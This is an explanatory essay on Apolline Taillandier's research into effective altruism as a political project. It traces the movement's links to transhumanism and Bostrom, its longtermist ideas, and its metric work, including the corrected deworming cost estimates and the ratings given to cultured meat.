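# Apolline Taillandier on effective altruism as a political project

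## Who Taillandier is and what effective altruism is

Apolline Taillandier is a political theorist and historian of political thought at the University of Cambridge. She works mainly on transhumanism, the view that people should use science and technology to improve or surpass the human condition, and on what transhumanists have taken from liberalism. She has also written with co-authors about effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide which donations, careers and causes do the most good. The two subjects overlap, since EA donors have paid for research at institutes with transhumanist roots, and some of EA's best-known arguments about the far future draw on the work of the transhumanist philosopher Nick Bostrom.

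EA is a charitable movement rather than a party, so the term "political project" needs explaining. Taillandier is interested in who decides what counts as a world problem, on whose authority, and what sort of society they take for granted in the solutions they favour.

### Career and writings

Taillandier studied at Sciences Po, a university in Paris that specialises in the social sciences. Her 2015 master's thesis there was about present-day justifications for eugenics in transhumanist writing. She then did a doctorate under Jenny Andersson, spent part of 2018 at Berkeley as a Fulbright fellow, and received the degree in June 2021.

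In her doctoral thesis, *In the name of posthumanity*, Taillandier (2021) traced transhumanist thought in the United States and Britain from the early 1960s onwards. She asked what transhumanist writers borrowed from liberalism and where they broke with it. Liberalism here means a broad family of political views, from social democratic to libertarian, that put individual liberty and a capitalist economy first. She took a contextualist approach, reading texts as contributions to the debates of their own time and place. She concluded that ideas about a posthuman future had entered liberal moral and political theory, policy analysis and machine learning. The abstract does not mention effective altruism.

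From 2021 to 2024 Taillandier held a joint postdoctoral post at the University of Cambridge and the University of Bonn. Her Cambridge page, which carries a 2026 copyright date, lists her as a Research Fellow at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies AI and society. A good part of her recent research is on a subject other than effective altruism, and the university describes a project on how feminist ideas influenced computer programming and computer education from the 1960s.

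Five of her writings bear on EA, though only the last has it as the main subject:

- The 2021 thesis, on how transhumanists used and altered liberal ideas.
- "Staring into the Singularity", a 2021 article in the journal *History and Theory*, on the stories transhumanists tell about future change. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology, usually AI, starts to advance too fast for people to follow.
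- A 2021 book chapter, Taillandier's *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*. Here the question is how libertarian, liberal and conservative writers have imagined the posthuman, and how the hope of transformation came to sit alongside warnings of catastrophe.
- A 2024 article with Duncan Bell, a Cambridge historian of political thought who had sat on her thesis committee. Bell and Taillandier (2024), in *Cosmos-Politanism*, asked what kinds of world order transhumanists have wanted since the First World War. EA comes up briefly, near the end.
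- A 2025 article with Neil Stephens, who studies laboratory-grown meat, and Samantha Vanderslott, who studies the politics of tropical diseases. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, asked how people in EA work out what a gift is worth, and what part claims to scientific and technical expertise play in that.

Taillandier does not seem to have written a single treatise on EA's political philosophy, so readers have to assemble her account of the movement from these pieces. The two papers that cover it most fully are joint work, so their arguments belong to Bell, Stephens and Vanderslott as much as to her.

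This may change with a book, *In the Name of Posthumanity: Liberalism, Transhumanism, and the Remaking of Nature*, which Taillandier listed as in preparation in a September 2024 CV, along with a handbook chapter called "Transhumanism as Ideology". Neither seems to have come out yet. She has published an article on Silicon Valley's alliance with the Trump administration, *La Silicon Valley a-t-elle peur du genre ?* ("Is Silicon Valley afraid of gender?"), in the French journal *Multitudes*. In it she rejects two explanations of the alliance, that digital culture was always authoritarian and that libertarian thought was always conservative. Her counterexample is transhumanism, whose followers dispute the limits of the body and the traditional family but can still repeat conventional ideas about gender. The article is about transhumanism and bears only indirectly on EA.

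Three of Taillandier's talks sound close to the subject, judging by their titles: "What's Wrong with Longtermism?" (Bonn, April 2023), "AI Safety: Knowledge and Ignorance on the Verge of Catastrophe" (Essex and Edinburgh, spring 2024) and "Liberalism at the End of the World" (Cambridge, September 2024). A fourth, "Containing Superintelligence? AI Safety and the Shadows of Cold War Liberalism", was on the programme of *AI and Ideology*, a symposium that Inalco, a Paris institute for languages, scheduled for 28 April 2026. Only the titles are available, and they are not enough to establish Taillandier's position.

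### The movement

The political theorist Theodore Lechterman (2020), in *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem*, describes EA as demanding that relatively affluent people give generously and test their choices rigorously for impartiality and cost-effectiveness. Many charities ask for generosity, so the testing is what distinguishes EA. It can lead donors far from the causes that first come to mind, because an impartial giver can't favour a neighbour over a stranger abroad.

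The movement is a little over fifteen years old. *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, a critical essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, traces it to two Oxford philosophers who were applying consequentialism, the view that an act's results determine whether it is right. Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who led the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, are the philosophers most closely tied to EA's beginnings there. The other leading figure is Peter Singer, an older philosopher known for arguing that animal suffering matters morally. Their popular books, including Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015), Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), brought the ideas to a wide public. Ord has compared what EA could do for the pursuit of good with what the scientific revolution did for the pursuit of truth.

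The American side of the movement came out of finance and technology. Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky, who had both worked in hedge funds, founded GiveWell, which recommends charities by how much they improve lives per dollar. By its own count, GiveWell directed more than $140 million to such charities in 2018. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, a former journalist, set up the grant-makers Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended over $170 million in grants for work on the risks of advanced AI, pandemics, criminal justice reform and animal welfare. One couple's foundation was therefore operating on a similar scale to the whole of GiveWell, which matters for any argument about who sets EA's priorities.

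People without a fortune can take part in two main ways, by donating part of their income or through their choice of career. Giving What We Can runs a pledge to give 10 per cent of one's income to effective non-profits. It aims the pledge at the richest 2 per cent of people in the world, a group that includes many who would not call themselves rich. The website 80,000 Hours, named for the rough length of a working life, advises people on careers in which they could do the most good. EA advocates have also promoted "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur, was one of the movement's best-known wealthy supporters before his disgrace.

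Members also meet at conferences, share houses and argue on online forums. They are a fairly narrow group. Taillandier and colleagues cite community surveys, the main one from 2019, in which members were mostly white men aged 25 to 34, non-religious, on the left or centre left, and living in the United States or Britain. More than 90 per cent had a degree, 20 per cent had gone to one of the world's top 20 universities, and 46 per cent were vegan. The movement may have changed since these surveys. Taillandier and her co-authors see a tension, both in the movement and in Silicon Valley, between egalitarian manners and steep differences in money and prestige.

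Most of the movement's effort goes into three causes. The oldest is global poverty and health, where EA donors typically pay for cheap, well-tried measures such as mosquito nets and deworming pills. Animal suffering was the next to become prominent. Animal Charity Evaluators, which began in 2012 as Effective Animal Activism, rates animal charities much as GiveWell rates charities that help people, and some EA donors back cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells without slaughter. The third cause is the long-term future, especially AI safety, meaning research and policy to prevent harm from advanced AI. Some money also goes into recruiting and organising for EA itself.

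Members call ranking these causes against one another cause prioritisation. They usually ask how important a problem is, how tractable (whether extra effort would help) and how neglected (how little others are already doing), a test known as the ITN framework. Over time, many EA organisations have shifted their focus from global poverty towards AI risk, and people inside the movement still disagree about whether they were right to.

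### Ideas behind the choices

Following that disagreement takes a handful of philosophical terms.

*Utilitarianism* is the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare, with everyone's welfare counting equally. If a sum of money could treat either one patient at home or fifty equally sick patients abroad, a utilitarian would have to prefer treating the fifty. Utilitarianism has strongly influenced EA, but a person can want their donations to do the most good without believing that nothing else matters morally.

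*Expected value* is a way to compare options whose results are uncertain. Multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the products:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

A charity that is certain to save 10 lives has an expected value of 10 lives. A risky project with a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a million lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 1,000 lives. By this measure the risky project is a hundred times better, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

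*Longtermism* comes in weaker and stronger forms. Taillandier and her co-authors define it as the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh much more in today's decisions than it does. They also quote a stronger version from a 2017 piece by Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, that the long-term future "matters more than anything else". Someone who accepts the weaker view can still care a great deal about the present and could even give everything to malaria charities, which is much harder to do after accepting the stronger one.

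An *existential risk* is one that could end humanity or permanently destroy its potential. This includes a disaster that left survivors but no hope of recovery, but not a terrible war from which civilisation recovered. Taillandier and her co-authors describe these risks as unlikely, though the definition doesn't require them to be.

Together, these ideas explain the pull towards AI safety. As an invented example, suppose a trillion people could live in the future if humanity survives, and a grant lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. A trillion divided by a billion is 1,000, so the grant saves 1,000 lives in expectation and beats one that will certainly save 500 people this year. But nobody can measure either the number of future people or the reduction in risk, and a critic can also reject counting people who may never exist as lives to save.

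*Transhumanism* is older than EA and has a different aim. Its followers want to use genetic engineering, nanotechnology, drugs and AI to enlarge human abilities, and eventually to produce what Bostrom calls "post-human" beings, with "vastly greater capacities than present human beings have". Someone can fund mosquito nets all their life without holding any view on transhumanism. Bell and Taillandier connect the two movements through Bostrom's work, which philosophers and investors in EA used to argue that reducing existential risk should be a major aim of philanthropy. On this view, the future beings whose welfare counts may be digital as well as biological. Bostrom also ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 to 2024, where scholars worked on the ethics of both human enhancement and giving.

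### Three kinds of evidence

Taillandier and her co-authors draw on three sorts of material, and each is good for a different question.

The texts are books, articles and archives, including the old mailing list of the Extropians, a libertarian group of transhumanists. A historian can use them to work out where an idea came from, what it meant to the people who used it, and how one thinker's version differs from another's. They are much weaker evidence of influence, because an EA donor who cites Bostrom may have been persuaded by his argument or may have found it useful only after deciding to give.

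Interviews, read together with the reports and rankings that EA organisations publish, can show how members decide in practice that one cause beats another, how far they trust their own figures, and what outside scientists make of them. A few dozen conversations can reveal a doubt that never appears in a published ranking, but not how many people in the movement share it.

Open Philanthropy's record consists of its grants and the explanations its staff published. It shows when the funder changed its mind about AI, what reasons it gave and how much money it then gave. This is the hardest evidence of the three, because a grant is a fact regardless of what anyone thinks of the reasoning behind it. But it comes from a single, very rich funder, and the written reasons may be tidier than the discussions that led to them.

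## Evidence from texts: the utilitarian and liberal roots

"Cosmos-Politanism" traces transhumanist thought in Britain and the United States from the 1920s to the present through six writers, most of whom died before effective altruism existed. Bell and Taillandier argue that transhumanists moved from socialism to liberalism over the century but still preferred changing human nature to changing institutions. They also kept their vanguardism, the belief that a scientific, economic or technical elite should lead social change. The title refers to the ambition, shared by most of them, to spread humanity or its successors into space. The link to EA is the last of the six, Nick Bostrom.

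### From socialism to liberalism

The geneticist J.B.S. Haldane and the crystallographer J.D. Bernal wrote in the aftermath of the First World War. Both wanted to abolish capitalism and looked to the Soviet Union as a model of scientific organisation. In *Daedalus* (1924) Haldane remarked that politicians had always had to fit institutions to human nature, whereas selective breeding might one day "change character as quickly as institutions". Bernal expected an "aristocracy of scientific intelligence" to lead the way. He thought unmodified people might end up in a "human zoo" run so well that they would never notice.

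Socialism disappeared from this tradition after 1945. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was an anti-communist liberal and the first director-general of UNESCO. Fereidoun Esfandiary, an Iranian-American futurist who renamed himself FM-2030, expected computer networks to make governments unnecessary. In the late 1980s the British philosopher Max More went further with extropianism, a libertarian transhumanism that rejected every social institution except the market.

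Alexander Thomas, a critic of transhumanism at the University of East London, agrees that the movement is deeply divided. But in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, Thomas (2025) objects to calling Esfandiary's position "post-ideological", arguing that a demand for radical technological development is itself an ideology. Bell and Taillandier present the post-ideological future as something Esfandiary's group longed for, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Thomas also objects more broadly that transhumanists treat technology as a way out of political and ethical disputes. Bell and Taillandier similarly conclude that most of the writers they study ultimately wanted a world without politics as we know it.

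Their category of liberalism includes both Huxley, who believed in international organisations, and extropians who wanted to privatise the police and the army. Calling Bostrom a liberal is therefore not very informative unless one specifies which kind.

### Bostrom's politics

Bostrom started out among the extropians. In 1998 he and others from their circle founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make room for other political views and to win academic respectability. He disagreed with the libertarians most clearly about reproduction. He argued that unguided evolution causes enormous suffering and that the "invisible hand" was unlikely to preserve things people value that don't help them compete, such as leisure and play. He proposed "directed evolution" instead. Individuals would be free to enhance themselves or choose their children's genetic traits, while the state would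 subsidise beneficial enhancements and ban harmful ones. Bell and Taillandier see this as a rejection of both laissez-faire and socialist eugenic planning.

Bostrom's moral case for changing humanity drew on utilitarian thinking about welfare and on population ethics, the branch of philosophy about how many people there should be and how good their lives should be. According to Bell and Taillandier, he and his colleagues argued that people alive today have special obligations to bring about the descendants with the highest moral capacity, whether biological or machine.

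One of the works they cite for this is Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", whose best-known line makes the reduction of existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". Critics often leave out the opening words of that sentence, "For standard utilitarians". Defenders of longtermism object that Bostrom was working out what follows from a theory and is not himself a consequentialist. The objection is fair, and it also applies to Bell and Taillandier's wording, because an obligation that follows from utilitarianism binds only people who accept utilitarianism.

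The qualification doesn't cover everything Bostrom wrote. In a 2002 passage that Bell and Taillandier quote, which is not addressed to utilitarians in particular, he argued that the need to prevent humanity's destruction overrides any normal moral prohibition on violating national sovereignty. He reasoned that nobody can learn from extinction by trial and error, and that neither evolution nor culture has equipped people to deal with dangers such as hostile AI. He thought markets would be little help, because measures that protect people in the distant future are seldom profitable now. That left international cooperation. More would have dismissed this argument, since he rejected the state altogether.

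Bell and Taillandier are most interested in Bostrom's idea of the "singleton", a single decision-making entity at the highest level of world order. It could be a world government or an AI system, a "global superintelligent Leviathan" able to enforce treaties between states. Bostrom thought that post-humans, being more competent than we are, could design it to serve everyone with "a say in its construction". He leaves open who would have that say. Bell and Taillandier regard the singleton as a new form of vanguardism, rule by an enlightened and benevolent elite that would eventually be non-human. They note that libertarian transhumanists made a similar criticism, using the term "AI vanguardism".

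### Is the preference for continuity conservative?

Bell and Taillandier find "liberal commitments" in Bostrom's later work. He would keep states and private companies, hopes to accommodate people with different values, and wants everyone to share in what AI produces. They also find "conservative implications", because the revolution is technological and the present powers stay in place while it happens. Haldane and Bernal wanted to abolish capitalism and the sovereign state, and Bostrom asks for very little political change by comparison.

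Their main evidence for the conservative side is a chapter on AI policy that Bostrom wrote with two colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, asked how policy should change if machines far more intelligent than people were on the way. They did not defend one political theory. They tried to work out how far each existing view ought to shift. Suppose someone now gives weight X to economic equality, and let Y stand for the special circumstances that superintelligent AI would bring. The task is to find the function f in

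new weight = f_Y(X)

If f adds a fixed amount to X, then socialists and libertarians should both care more about equality, though they will still disagree about how much it matters. The method is called a "vector field" approach because it gives a direction of change from every starting point.

The argument for continuity concerns two kinds of upheaval. *Concentration* means that wealth or influence becomes more unequal. In the extreme case, one person, company or country controls everything. *Permutation* means that people's present position in society stops predicting their future one. Bostrom and colleagues write that one should want continuity "to the extent that one disvalues" such shifts. One might disvalue them, they say, because of a moral theory such as the social contract or because one expects to lose out.

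So the argument is conditional, and Bell and Taillandier quote the condition. Just before the quotation, they are less accurate: they attribute to the chapter the view that drastic technological change was likely to leave economic elites and powerful states better off. Bostrom and colleagues explicitly say they are not claiming that concentration or permutation is likely, only that extreme versions are more likely with superintelligence than without it.

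Bostrom and colleagues omit this condition when they list the features they would want in a policy. The list includes "a reasonable degree of continuity", enough to maintain order and to keep concentration and permutation from being "unnecessarily large". They say that a strong proposal would ideally satisfy every item on their lists to a high degree. Anyone who read only the list would take continuity for an unconditional recommendation.

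How conservative continuity is depends on which upheaval it prevents. A socialist could agree to prevent concentration, but preventing permutation protects whoever is on top now. Bostrom and colleagues concede in a footnote that if everybody swapped places at random, the poor would gain on average and the elites would lose. They add that people who favour redistribution usually want less inequality, not for a few of the poor to change places with the rich. Their neutrality also favours the influential, because they try to be neutral between the views and interests found "amongst influential actors".

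Other items on the list are hard to call conservative. Bostrom and his co-authors argue that everyone alive during the transition should get a share of the benefits, because everyone bears the risk. Their example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. They also imagine using 5 per cent of world output to pay every human being $40,000 a year, which they estimate would take an economy 50 to 75 times the size it was in 2017. The proposal is generous, but the money comes from growth, so today's rich would not have to give up anything they already have. This fits Bell and Taillandier's description of a plan to keep the balance of power steady during the transition and redistribute afterwards. Bell and Taillandier are right about where the argument tends to lead, but their reading would be too strong as an account of what Bostrom and his co-authors set out to defend.

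The case for a singleton is also conditional. Bostrom and colleagues want someone to be able to stabilise the world if a failure of global coordination would otherwise be catastrophic, and a singleton is one way to do it. They mention alternatives that are not much milder, namely intensive global surveillance and strict suppression of dangerous technology or scientific knowledge. In another footnote they urge scholars and philanthropists to put more into understanding "possibilities for world government".

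On vanguardism, Bell and Taillandier quote Bostrom and colleagues' wish that "the right experts are selected, listened to, and understood". The quotation seems less like a call for rule by experts in context, because Bostrom and colleagues then warn that a politician who can't follow a technical argument is at a disadvantage against one who can. They want rulers who understand the technology themselves, though they also want them to be able to impose global arrangements much faster than treaties usually allow.

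This chapter raises a difficulty for one part of the larger thesis. Bell and Taillandier say that transhumanists put human nature before institutions, but the most influential living transhumanist writes at length about treaties, voting rules and benefit-sharing. They recognise that his policy proposals depart from Esfandiary and More, and answer that he wants to strengthen existing institutions rather than remake them. That answer concerns how much institutional change he seeks, and doesn't show that he thinks institutions matter less than biology.

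### How liberal is longtermism?

"Conservative" is a criticism only if the existing order needs replacing, and Goldstein and Salib, in their 2026 paper *Liberalism Forever*, think it doesn't. They want to keep liberalism, by which they mean market economies under democratic government, into a far future that includes space colonies and very capable AI. Their complaint about longtermists is almost the reverse of Bell and Taillandier's. They think longtermists are too quick to look for new institutions and pay too little attention to what elections, contracts, taxes and competition can already do. They call longtermists "faint-hearted" liberals because some longtermist proposals sound liberal in the abstract but could turn out illiberal in practice.

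One of Goldstein and Salib's examples is Toby Ord and William MacAskill's "long reflection". Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, working out what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. Goldstein and Salib point out that at 3 per cent annual growth an economy becomes roughly 360 times larger in 200 years. Growth on that scale changes society radically, so a society that wanted to finish reflecting first would have to stop growing. They wonder whether that would mean bans on space colonisation and AI development. If the long reflection is just the ordinary debate of a free society, it has been going on for centuries and they can't see what its supporters are adding.

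Goldstein and Salib's other example is "viatopia", MacAskill's name for a society well placed to steer itself towards a very good future. He defines it as one whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. In the example, a small group of well-meaning people could seize power and end democracy, with a 20 per cent chance of producing such a society and otherwise nothing of value. The expected value is 0.2 × 50, or 10 per cent of the best outcome. A liberal society that was certain to reach 45 per cent would be far better in expectation, but it would fall short of the threshold. Goldstein and Salib are unsure which of the two a believer in viatopia should choose. The case is artificial, and ordinary expected-value reasoning favours the liberal society. But it shows that longtermists who support democracy because it usually gives good results would have to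 abandon it if the expected values favoured another system. The same is true of Goldstein and Salib, who also defend liberal institutions by their results.

Andreas Schmidt, a philosopher at the University of Groningen, gives freedom a more secure place. In *The Freedom of Future People* (2023), Schmidt defines freedom by the options a person actually has, and argues that people who value it now have reason to value it for later generations. As a legal example, Schmidt cites a ruling in which the German Constitutional Court overturned a climate bill for pushing too much of the burden of cutting emissions into the future. Schmidt also argues, conversely, that longtermists should be liberals, because nobody knows what future people will need or which moral theory is right.

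Schmidt accepts that this can justify some restrictions on people today, such as limits on emissions, but thinks that what protects freedom in the long run usually also protects it now. For Schmidt, freedom is partly a matter of respect, not only a good to increase, so people should not severely violate the freedom of others, including those not yet born. A longtermist who accepted this would find it harder than Bostrom did in 2002 to justify overriding a protection because the stakes were high, though Schmidt is concerned with persons and not the sovereignty of states.

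Longtermism and liberalism are compatible, but accepting one doesn't commit anyone to the other. Whether someone counts as a liberal also depends on the definition. Bell and Taillandier consider More's extropians liberals because the extropians put individual liberty and capitalism first. The extropians would not count as liberals under Goldstein and Salib's definition, which requires democracy.

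### From transhumanism to effective altruism

In her 2021 chapter, *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, Taillandier describes how transhumanists came to existential risk as a concern, which gave them a cause to offer charitable donors. Some of the writers she discusses hoped for revolutionary change, and others for gradual progress through the ethical use of enhancement. The wish to reduce existential risk, so that intelligence and civilisation survive, has the most in common with longtermism, because its aim is to preserve what humanity already has.

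Taillandier's article *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (2021) helps to explain how utilitarian reasoning fits into a history of liberalism. She identifies different "liberal" ideas about what drives history. For some transhumanists it is the unlimited liberty of the individual, and for others the market's power to organise knowledge. A third idea is the "rational aggregation of individual interests over the long term", which is close to how utilitarians add up welfare across generations. EA's practice of comparing causes by total benefit clearly resembles this idea.

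Bell and Taillandier devote only part of a paragraph to direct evidence that EA took these ideas from Bostrom, citing work by Ord, MacAskill and Holden Karnofsky. This is enough to show that EA drew on Bostrom. But EA also drew on Peter Singer, whose concern for distant strangers and animals did not come from ideas about the posthuman. Taillandier and colleagues note that Singer had reservations about putting existential risk ahead of poverty.

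Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, makes a much stronger claim. In her working paper *Effective Altruism* (2023), she calls EA a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". On this view, the movement's leaders and funders set out to make transhumanism look like a natural extension of foreign aid. Gleiberman thanks Taillandier for commenting on an earlier version, but this doesn't mean Taillandier agrees.

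Some of Gleiberman's evidence is striking. In 2002 the transhumanist James Hughes advised the movement to give up its "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and stress safety and fair distribution. The same year the Singularity Institute, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had helped start, asked donors, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" In 2006 Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research to end ageing, argued that this research would add more years of healthy life than feeding the starving. All three examples resemble EA, though they predate it. Gleiberman also cites a 2006 paper that Ord wrote with Bostrom, and finds that the goals of the early extropians closely match the projects promoted by the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker run by two of EA's co-founders.

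These documents show that transhumanists wanted respectability, that they used charitable arguments to get it, and that some of them knew EA's founders. They don't show that the founders used malaria nets as cover. Hughes was writing years before the movement existed, and people who share acquaintances and a way of calculating can arrive at the same projects without a plan. Gleiberman places the founders in an online subculture that formed around Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others in the mid-2000s, whereas the usual history starts with Oxford philosophers and former hedge-fund workers. The Trojan horse thesis is easier to believe on Gleiberman's account, but establishing it would require evidence of intent, such as private letters or testimony from someone who was there.

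In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres (2024) group EA with transhumanism differently. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these overlapping ideologies drive the race to build artificial general intelligence, and trace them to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. Bell and Taillandier cite their article when discussing the money now going to transhumanist causes, and also document plenty of eugenics, from Haldane to Esfandiary. But the bundle emphasizes what these ideologies have in common, whereas Bell and Taillandier are interested in why Haldane, More and Bostrom, who all wanted to improve the species, disagreed about property and the state. The bundle also includes people who give to malaria charities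 and have never thought about AI, only because they are part of EA.

A researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute told Taillandier and colleagues that the ambition to reshape the long-term future made EA "the continuation of transhumanism in a much wider sense". The researcher worked where the two movements were closest, so the remark is good evidence that some people there saw a continuity, but poor evidence of what donors elsewhere thought. The phrase "a much wider sense" is also vague. It could mean that EA carries on the transhumanist programme with more money and followers, or equally that EA has kept the concern for the far future but dropped the wish to become posthuman.

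A historian can use texts to show that Ord and MacAskill took the concept of existential risk from Bostrom, who developed it while thinking about posthuman futures. But people who want none of those futures can also use the concept, so the texts can't settle what its users want. A donor who funds AI safety research may hope for digital minds across the galaxy or may just want their grandchildren to survive.

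## Evidence from interviews and documents: measurement and political neutrality

To understand how a charity evaluator compares mosquito nets with cultivated meat, Taillandier and colleagues drew on three studies that they had begun separately and then spent four years comparing. Books by Bostrom and Ord explain why someone might care about extinction, but they reveal little about how evaluators make such comparisons.

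| Study | Fieldwork | Original interviews | Further interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected tropical diseases (Vanderslott) | 2013–2017 | 55 | 5 |
| Cultured meat (Stephens) | 2010–2023 | 76 | 20 |
| EA, existential risk and transhumanism (Taillandier) | 2016–2021 | 46 | 15, on AI safety |

Vanderslott spoke to scientists, officials and charity workers for a history of health policy. Stephens interviewed scientists, funders and supporters of cultured meat and observed them at work. Taillandier met people in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London while researching the political history of transhumanism.

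### Metric work and the ITN framework

The 2025 paper's argument depends on two terms. *Philanthropic metric work* means making and revising the measures, categories and rankings by which people judge charities. Taillandier and her co-authors study how people choose what to count, define it and change the definition when it stops being useful, more than they study the finished numbers. *Technoscientific worldmaking* means reshaping fields of science and technology and thereby defining what counts as a world problem and who suffers from it, whether the global poor, all beings that can feel, or people not yet born.

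The ITN framework, EA's test of importance, tractability and neglectedness, is the best-known product of this work. Open Philanthropy, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving, devised it. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the careers site turns it into a formula:

good done per extra dollar = (good done by solving the whole problem × share solved by doubling current spending) ÷ current spending

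The two problems below are invented, as an illustration.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy years gained annually if solved | 10 million | 1 million |
| Share solved by doubling spending | 10% | 1% |
| Current annual spending | $1 billion | $1 million |
| Healthy years gained per extra $1,000 | 1 | 10 |

Problem B is smaller and harder to solve, yet a donor does ten times more good there because hardly anyone else is paying for it. But if doubling the spending on B would solve only 0.01 per cent of it, A is ten times better. Tractability is usually the hardest of the three to estimate, and 80,000 Hours admits that for problems needing new techniques the scores usually come from judgement calls. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, the site has also redefined tractability, replacing a qualitative score with the percentage of the problem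 that doubling resources would solve. Some people in EA dislike the weight the formula gives to neglect. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on the movement's forum, argues that it is far too heavy.

The result also depends on how broadly one defines a problem. "Combating malaria" will score better than "global health" because malaria is an especially promising part of it. A motivated analyst could raise or lower a cause's rank just by describing it differently, as 80,000 Hours warns its readers.

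### Which diseases are neglected?

The World Health Organization lists 20 neglected tropical diseases, including dengue, leprosy and schistosomiasis, a parasitic worm infection. They have little in common biologically. Campaigners began using the label in the early 2000s to attract international donors, and defined the group by contrast with the "big three" of HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria.

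In 2015 Giving What We Can had an intern, Max Dalton, investigate whether research into tropical diseases was a good use of donations. Dalton, who later became director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, had studied philosophy, politics and economics and had never worked on these diseases. In his report, *Medical Research* (2015), he tried to estimate what an additional dollar would achieve, which can differ greatly from what the average dollar has achieved. He grouped the big three with the neglected diseases because they met the same criteria and probably received too little money compared with other illnesses. Taillandier and colleagues regard this as a new definition of "neglected" that challenged the one campaigners and scientists were using.

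Dalton was more careful than this suggests. He called the whole group "tropical diseases", kept "neglected tropical diseases" for the established list, and noted that the big three were better funded and caused more illness than most of the others. But one of his headings introduces reasons to focus on "neglected tropical disease research", and the text beneath it covers the whole group. He still differed from campaigners, who treated neglect as a status that set certain diseases apart. Dalton treated it as a matter of degree, to be weighed against how much illness a disease causes. On that approach malaria can rank higher than diseases on the neglected list, and GiveWell's top charities in 2017 included two that fight it.

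Dalton found the existing estimates biased and unreliable. He thought some research would probably beat the best charities, but he couldn't say whether finding it would be worth the cost.

### Who found the deworming error?

When Giving What We Can launched in 2009, deworming was the most cost-effective charitable work it could find, at about $5 per DALY. A DALY, or disability-adjusted life year, is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. One of the group's main sources was a reference work by the Disease Control Priorities Project, a joint venture of the World Bank, the World Health Organization and two other bodies, which listed the cost of treating intestinal worms as $3.41 per DALY.

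GiveWell found the errors in the project's estimates and published them in 2011, though Taillandier and colleagues credit Cochrane, a British charity that reviews medical evidence. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* describes how months of correspondence with six scholars produced the spreadsheet behind the $3.41 estimate. The spreadsheet contained five errors. One was to count every child at risk of a symptom as having it, and another was to apply the figures to a population of the wrong size. As a result, about 22 per cent of a group of Latin American schoolchildren appeared to have cognitive impairment from roundworm, when the correct share was 0.23 per cent. The official weight for the severity of that impairment was also far too high, because someone had swapped it with the weight for another symptom. Correcting all five errors raised the cost from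 $3.41 to $326.43 per DALY. The scholars confirmed the major errors. GiveWell thought the corrected figure was too high, and its own best estimate was $30 to $80.

Cochrane's separate July 2012 review pooled 42 papers and found no significant evidence that treating whole populations, without first testing for worms, improved nutrition or school performance. Giving What We Can's *Neglected Tropical Diseases* (2012), the post that Taillandier and her co-authors cite, discusses the review separately from the errors, and refers readers to GiveWell for the latter. It raised the cost estimate to around $170 per DALY, using GiveWell's newer work.

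The correction affects the argument because Taillandier and colleagues tell this story just after quoting people in EA who worried about their lack of credentials, including one who said that "everybody is self-taught". Self-taught outsiders caught the mistake, which was in a chapter by 18 authors, many of them leading specialists. But the outsiders needed the specialists' help to read the tables, and both GiveWell and Giving What We Can had relied on the wrong figure before anyone checked it.

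A later change at GiveWell is a better example of metric work. The Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which the parasitologist Alan Fenwick founded in 2002, became a top charity in 2011 and lost that status in 2022. GiveWell wrote in *Changes to our top charity criteria, and a new giving option* that its view of the deworming charities had not changed. It had added a requirement that top charities be very likely to have a substantial effect, because it believed most donors wanted that assurance. Deworming is cheap and has a small chance of raising incomes a lot in later life, so it did not meet the new requirement but could still receive money from a different fund.

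The assessment can also be disputed. Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* objects that GiveWell models the economic benefits of deworming as lasting 40 years without decline, which conflicts with data from the main study it uses.

### Backing cultured meat

People in EA are helping to create a new product, cultured meat, as well as delivering existing ones. Researchers presented the first laboratory-grown burger in 2013, and companies have sold small quantities of cultured meat in Singapore since late 2020 and in the United States since 2023. Nobody yet knows how to make it cheaply on a large scale.

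Animal Charity Evaluators gave its "Standout Charity" rating to New Harvest, a non-profit that promotes cultured meat, in 2015, and its highest rating to another such non-profit, the Good Food Institute, in 2016. Its reviewers thought cultured meat could plausibly reduce demand for conventional meat, but they described their own "back-of-the-envelope calculation" for New Harvest as "too speculative". When the Good Food Institute projected that cultured meat could compete on price in about a decade, the reviewers replied that 10 to 70 years might be more realistic. Sentience Politics, another EA group, expected many of the assumptions in such estimates to be wrong, but still concluded that investing in cultured meat was worthwhile because so few others were doing it.

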